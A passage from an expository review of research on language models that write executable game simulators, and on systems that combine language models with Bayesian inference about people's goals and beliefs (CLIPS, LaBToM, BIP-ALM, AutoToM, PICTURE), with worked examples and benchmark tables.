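Wong and colleagues found several such mistakes by reading their programs. Some descriptions defined a canoe team's speed as the average of its members' speeds, but the code did not average them. If the code adds the speeds instead, it still picks the right winner when the teams are the same size, so testing it on such races wouldn't expose the error. At first, the programs also did not represent the order of events, so they could not express that a pulled muscle weakens an athlete only in later matches. The language model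 could write programs that did this once its prompt included a worked example and ready-made functions for the order of events, but it had trouble inventing such functions itself.

Slow inference is easy to notice. In one program, each athlete has a 0.05 chance of pulling a muscle in a match. If a remark in the story establishes that Kay pulled one, the inference engine discards about 19 of every 20 runs before it considers any other evidence. For stories with remarks like this, Wong and colleagues cut the number of samples from 1,000 to 500 to save time.

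Simulators written in ordinary code have an advantage here, because the system can test them against recorded outcomes. Aguilar Martín shows that a program can pass such a test perfectly and still get important situations wrong. He used a small chess variant with an extra rule that if the game reaches 100 moves, counting both players' moves, the side with more pieces left wins. The rule decides about 2.5% of games between players who move at random, but about half of games between competent players.

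The usual test records random games. If a rule decides a share $r$ of them, the chance that it never comes up in $N$ games is

$$(1-r)^N$$

With $r=0.025$ and 40 games, this is about 36%. Bringing it below 1% would take around 180 games. Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4 mini write the game 20 times from rules that omitted the extra rule. Nine of the programs passed the test with a perfect score. Search with these nine won 34.5% of games against search with the true rules, where an equal opponent would have won about half. A hand-written program that differed only in the missing rule won 40.4%, so the language model's programs probably had other small faults. All 20 programs written from the complete rules passed, and they played almost as well as the true rules.

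More examples didn't help. Even in the ten runs where the recorded games included an ending that only the missing rule could explain, the language model never wrote a program that passed. Aguilar Martín concludes that language models translate the rules they receive and don't infer missing ones. This seems too general, because he allowed at most five rounds of correction in these runs, and other agents, which work for longer, had already inferred the rules of whole games.

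A better test includes the situations that a good player would reach. In a second game, built to make this problem as severe as possible, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks based on 2,000 random games. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the random games with a game by a competent player, four checks failed and exposed the fault. This test requires a competent player who already knows the real game, and such a player is seldom available for an unfamiliar problem.

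Other systems test longer predictions. In *VisualPatchWorld (2026)*, a language model revises a simulator over four rounds, and the system keeps the version that does best over 25 steps. Small errors can add up across that many steps, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. *Mind-Studio (2026)* compares the screens a program predicts several steps ahead with those of a real Atari game, pixel by pixel.

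An agent can also check the program while using it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent built for a set of unfamiliar video games. The agent has a tool that carries out a plan one action at a time and compares each new screen with the program's prediction. The tool stops at the first difference, and the agent has to correct the program. This reveals a wrong rule as soon as it affects a prediction, but that may be too late if mistakes can't be undone.

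### Whether stronger models still need the program

The games in that study come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives players no instructions, so they have to find out what the buttons do and what the goal is. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%, according to Rodionov. By May, his agent could complete 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4. Since it wasn't given the rules, it must have inferred them from what happened on the screen. But this first study did not compare the agent with one that had no written world model, so the gain could have come from the language model alone.

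Rodionov (2026) filled this gap in July with *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, which compared four game-playing agents. The first kept only a description of the game in words. The second also had to maintain a working simulator and planner. The third was also regularly prompted to simplify its code, and the fourth also got ready-made templates and tools to check its simulator against everything it had seen. The scores combine the levels completed with the number of actions taken, relative to people playing for the first time.

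| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Simulator | Simulator, simplified | Simulator, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
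| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

Requiring the agent to write a simulator did not reliably help by itself. With GPT-5.4 at extra high effort, the agent with a plain simulator scored higher than the words-only agent, but it scored lower at the other three settings where Rodionov tested it. The agent with the checked simulator scored highest every time. It gained templates and tools along with the checks, so the checks may not explain all of the improvement. Using a better language model usually raised scores more than any of these additions.

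It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the checked simulator's advantage over the words-only agent is shrinking. From the top row to the bottom, its lead is 5.0, 13.1, 6.8, 2.3, 6.6 and 2.8 points. Each agent played each game only once, so some of this variation is probably chance. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored so close to 100 that a large lead was impossible. The advantage grew when measured as the share of the words-only agent's shortfall from 100 that the checked simulator removed. At extra high effort, that share was 8% for GPT-5.5 and 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

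The practical case for the simulator has weakened, though. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level with only a description in words, and took 41% fewer actions than people. It used about a third as many tokens (weighted by price) as the checked simulator used at the lower effort setting. The games were public before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so both models may have seen material about them in training. The comparison needs repeating on unpublished games.

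The words-only agent could still write and run short Python programs at any time. The only difference was that it didn't have to maintain a complete simulator. These results therefore suggest that engineers no longer need to require an explicit model, because the foundation model may be able to judge when a program is worth writing. They don't show that a strong foundation model can do without explicit models.

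## Language models combined with inference about goals and beliefs

An agent can use what appears on the screen to correct its simulator of a video game, but an assistant can't see what a user wants and has to infer it from what the user does and says. Inverse planning can interpret actions by finding the goal that would make them sensible. It needs help with speech, because nobody can list in advance all the ways to ask for even a simple object like a key. Language models are very good at interpreting such varied requests, and several groups, most of them including Tenenbaum, have combined them with inverse planning.

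### A request for a cup

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS. It watches a person act, receives a request in ordinary English and decides how to help. CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal and has planned what both of them should do to reach it. A planner calculates how likely the person's actions would be under each possible goal. The language model estimates how likely the person's words would be if they meant a particular part of the plan. Bayes' rule combines the two:

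$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{action},\text{words})\propto P(\text{goal})\,P(\text{action}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{words}\mid\text{goal})$$

Suppose Mia walks to the worktop in her kitchen and says to a robot, "Could you get me a cup?" She might want to make coffee, bake a cake or pour a child some juice. The coffee machine and the flour are on the worktop, and the juice is in the fridge across the room. Before she moves or speaks, the robot assigns the three goals equal probability. The probabilities in this table for her walk and her words are invented.

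| Goal | Probability of the walk | Probability of the words | Product | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, in a mug | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.77 |
| Cake, with a measuring cup | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.15 |
| Juice, in a plastic cup | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

Coffee becomes a clear favourite only when the walk and the words are combined. The walk alone would leave coffee and cake tied at 0.47, while the words alone would give coffee 0.5 and juice 0.4.

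The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose bringing the wrong cup delays Mia by 20 seconds. A mug works for juice, so it is wrong only if she is baking, and the expected cost of bringing it is 0.15 × 20, or about 3 seconds. The expected cost of bringing the measuring cup is about 17 seconds. The robot can therefore help sensibly before it is sure what she wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the rules of each environment and the list of steps that people are likely to mention, but used existing language models without modifying them. They chose older base models from OpenAI, one with only 6.7 billion weights. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, suited this task better than models with further training because they spread their probability over more ways of saying the same thing.

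CLIPS updates its estimate of Mia's goal from her actions but not from its own. If it also used its own actions, a robot that was standing still might infer that she had a goal for which she needed no help.

The main test used 30 puzzles in which a player heads for one of four gems, some behind locked doors, and makes one request. A player who needs two red keys might ask for only one, but CLIPS fetches both. One hundred people each judged 15 puzzles. Agreement in the table is the correlation with their average judgments.

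| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Agreement about the goal | Agreement about how to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

People gave the true goal a probability of 0.67 on average. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received the same instructions and the last frame of each animation. It gave the true goal 0.29, barely better than guessing among four gems. But it may have had trouble reading the maze or planning a route through it, so its score may be weak evidence of how well it understands the player's intentions. The rows for words alone and actions alone are better evidence, because each keeps the planner and the language model and removes only one source of information. CLIPS showed the same advantage in 25 household tasks.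 For example, if someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, CLIPS has to infer that they want three of each.

CLIPS works through every combination of goal and plan, which is feasible when the goal is one of four gems but not when it could be anything a person might want in a day. It also never asks questions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding clarifying ones. In the persuasion game, o1-preview lost mainly because it asked too few questions.

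### Sentences about what someone believes

The puzzles are harder to interpret when the keys are hidden in boxes, because the player may be wrong about where they are. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) used such puzzles in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* to test LaBToM, a system that judges sentences like "The player believes that box 3 may contain a red key".

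An 8-billion-weight Llama model translates the sentence into a formal language that the researchers designed. In this language, "might" means that the player gives something a probability of at least 0.20, and "must" means at least 0.95. Inverse planning infers the player's beliefs from the boxes the player visits or walks past. If the player's inferred probability that box 3 holds the key is one in three, "might be in box 3" is true and "must be in box 3" is false.

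Nearly 200 people rated such sentences in 20 puzzles. LaBToM's scores correlated with their average ratings at 0.76. GPT-4o reached 0.52 at best, even when given a written account of the player's moves and people's ratings of four other sentences about the same puzzle. GPT-4o rated many sentences at 0.8 or above that people found quite unlikely. The correlation was only 0.10 for a version of LaBToM that assumed the player knew where all the keys were, so the belief variable is essential here.

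The hand-designed language made Llama's translations much more accurate. Llama got 91% of them right when the researchers restricted its output to valid expressions in that language, but only 42% when it had to translate into bare comparisons of probabilities, which can express the same claims.

The comparison with GPT-4o somewhat favours LaBToM, because Ying and colleagues tuned its thresholds to the same ratings they used to score it. They report that the result holds even with the least favourable settings. The model of belief is also coarse. A player's initial belief consists of three equal parts, so any claim starts with a probability of 0, one third, two thirds or 1. "Believes" requires 0.75 and "is certain" requires 0.95, so at the start of a puzzle both apply only to claims with a probability of 1.

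### When the language model predicts the action

CLIPS and LaBToM need exact rules for what every move does. In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the planner with a language model. Their benchmark has 600 two-choice questions about simulated people searching for objects at home. In one, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one inside? She probably does, even though the cabinet holds only crisps, wine and a remote control.

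BIP-ALM turns the video and text into a list of facts about where things are and what the person did. Hand-written rules update the person's beliefs as the person looks around. A small language model, trained further on 1,000 simulated episodes, then estimates how likely the person's actions would be if each answer were true. The method picks the answer that makes those actions more likely.

BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4V and 93.0% for people. GPT-4V was right 94% of the time when the object was in the container and 13% of the time when it wasn't. It seems to have answered based on what was actually in the container, like the rule that always names the marble's present location. BIP-ALM also did worse on false beliefs, scoring 68% when the object wasn't in the container and 88% when it was.

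BIP-ALM had an advantage because it was trained on episodes from the simulator that produced the test. That can't fully explain its performance, because a video model trained on the same episodes did no better than chance. Some objects in the simulated homes were also in places that violated common sense, so a general language model might have scored lower by relying on where people usually keep things.

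*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) combined language models of up to 405 billion parameters with inference about goals and beliefs. It reports that this hybrid approach also gave better results with larger models.

### Letting the language model choose the variables

BIP-ALM assumes one person looking for one object. A hand-built model like this can do worse than a language model alone when it is used outside its intended setting. On *MuMA-ToM* (2024), a set of questions about people interacting with each other, BIP-ALM scored 34%, while GPT-4o alone scored 64%.

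In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose the model for each question. GPT-4o proposed which variables mattered, suggested a few possible values for each, and estimated how likely each value was given the others. The researchers supplied the variables it could choose from (such as goal, belief and observation), the ways those variables could influence one another, and the arithmetic for combining the estimates.

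In one story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then chews them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. AutoToM first modeled only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed. This model gave a probability of 0.50 that she thought the roses were fresh. AutoToM measures this uncertainty as entropy, which was 0.693 nats, and adds a small penalty for the model's complexity, which was 0.04. The total exceeded the threshold of 0.693, so AutoToM added Kavya's goal and actions to the model. These are evidence that she thought the roses were fresh, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows a monkey has chewed.

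Averaged over five benchmarks, AutoToM scored 81%, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. Models that the researchers specified by hand scored 83%. Since GPT-4o also supplied AutoToM's estimates, the gain must come from how the method divides up the problem and recombines the answers. The gain was largest on MMToM-QA (32 percentage points) and smallest on BigToM (4.5).

AutoToM's stopping rule rewards certainty rather than correctness. With a penalty of 0.04, a probability of about 0.64 is enough for AutoToM to accept a model, even if the model omits something important. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes overlooks a relevant variable, and that GPT-4o's estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

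Thought tracing, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, has even less fixed structure. It keeps several plain-English guesses about a character's mind and gives each a weight. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) traces the method to sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that update a set of weighted guesses as evidence arrives.

Suppose Ben leaves a dinner early without a word. The language model generates two guesses, that Mia thinks he is angry with her or that she thinks he is tired, so no designer has to include tiredness as a variable in advance. It gives each guess a weight of 0.5. Mia then sends Ben an apology, which the language model rates as six times as likely if she thinks he is angry, so the weight on that guess rises to 0.86. Later she tells a friend that Ben works too hard. If this remark is four times as likely under the guess that she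 thinks he is tired, the weight on the first guess falls to 0.60. These numbers are invented too.

In thought tracing, only the cycle of guessing and reweighting is built by hand, and the language model supplies everything else. Kim and colleagues reported that the method outperformed ordinary language models on several benchmarks. But *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reprints results from their paper in which reasoning models also beat most ordinary models, although GPT-4o sometimes matched them.

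### How sensible people have to be

All these methods infer what people think by assuming that people act more or less sensibly. Suppose Mia always goes to the worktop first, out of habit, to put down her bag. Her walk then carries no information, and the robot should rely on her words, which imply probabilities of 0.5 for coffee and 0.4 for juice. If it still treats the walk as purposeful, it will assign 0.77 to coffee and only 0.08 to juice.

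CLIPS partly allows for mistakes by treating the reliability of a person's choices as unknown, so it can infer that someone is careless. But it assumes that a careless person's mistakes have no consistent direction and that serious mistakes are less frequent than minor ones. A habit biases choices in the same direction each time, so the model can easily mistake it for a goal.

Collins and colleagues defend approximate rationality as a starting point, arguing that people are neither perfectly rational nor too unpredictable to model.

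Some errors make sense once an observer finds the false belief behind them. WatChat, a 2024 system by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, infers such beliefs in programmers. In JavaScript, `"10" - 1` gives the number 9, but `"10" + 1` gives the text "101". A programmer who expected 11 may believe that the plus sign turns text into numbers, as the minus sign does. WatChat assumes that the programmer reasons correctly from a misconception about the language. It looks for a mistaken version of the rules that would produce the result the programmer expected, and then explains where the real rules differ.

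The published tests provide little evidence of how much harm the rationality assumption does, because most of the people in them are simulated. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much time CLIPS saved, the "human" was a program that followed a plan to its goal, much as CLIPS assumes people do. Jin and colleagues added 120 questions about three real people, who steered a character around two unfamiliar flats, and report that BIP-ALM still worked. But they had told those people what to find, and people searching for an assigned object, such as a wine glass, are unusually single-minded.

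### Getting the gain from a better prompt

If these methods help mainly by making a language model consider what someone knows, a prompt might do the same. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) ask the model which events the character does and doesn't know about, tell it to think step by step, and then ask for the answer. They use no explicit variables or probabilities.

An earlier prompting method, SimToM, has the model delete the events a character missed and answer from what remains. Jeon and Lee checked 50 questions and found that in 30% of them, GPT-3.5 wrongly deleted events the character knew about. With PICTURE, it misjudged such events in 6%. On ToMi, a set of stories like the Sally-Anne test, SimToM raised GPT-3.5's score on false beliefs from 65% to 81% but lowered its score on the true-belief controls from 70% to 51%. PICTURE raised both scores, to 84% and 72%.

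Part of the effect may come just from mentioning the character's mind. When Jeon and Lee replaced their question with an instruction to completely ignore what the character thinks, GPT-3.5 still got 77% of the false-belief questions right, compared with 55% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. A remark about the weather produced no such gain.

AutoToM and PICTURE can be roughly compared where both used GPT-4o.

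| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone, then with AutoToM | GPT-4o alone, then with PICTURE |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77%, 88% | 75%, 92% |
| BigToM | 82%, 87% | 92%, 97% |

The starting scores differ, especially on BigToM, so the two studies evidently didn't run identical tests. Still, on short stories the prompt seems to raise scores at least as much as the explicit model does, and it is much simpler. The explicit model may help more when beliefs are nested. On HiToM, AutoToM raised GPT-4o's score from 50% to 73%. PICTURE added only 6 or 7 points on the third- and fourth-order questions, though with GPT-3.5. Jeon and Lee also did not test MMToM-QA, where AutoToM gained most.

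Newer models weaken the case for both methods. Gong and colleagues found that o3 scored 75% on HiToM without any explicit model, about the same as AutoToM with GPT-4o. De Haan and colleagues observed that reasoning models sometimes work through what each character knows without being prompted. A method that makes GPT-4o take this step may add much less to a model that already takes it, just as requiring a simulator added little for the strongest coding agents.

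Some of the newest comparisons still use small models. The most recent models Jeon and Lee use are Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, and *Who Knows What* (October 2026) reruns AutoToM with two open 8-billion-parameter models. These results do not establish whether explicit inference would still help a frontier model of late 2026.

The explicit model's errors are easier to trace, an advantage that accuracy scores do not measure. If the robot brings Mia a mug while she is baking, she can look up the 0.15 it gave to cake and see that it put too little weight on the flour. With AutoToM or thought tracing, she could still read the number, but it would be a language model's estimate, and the calculation would not show how the model arrived at it.
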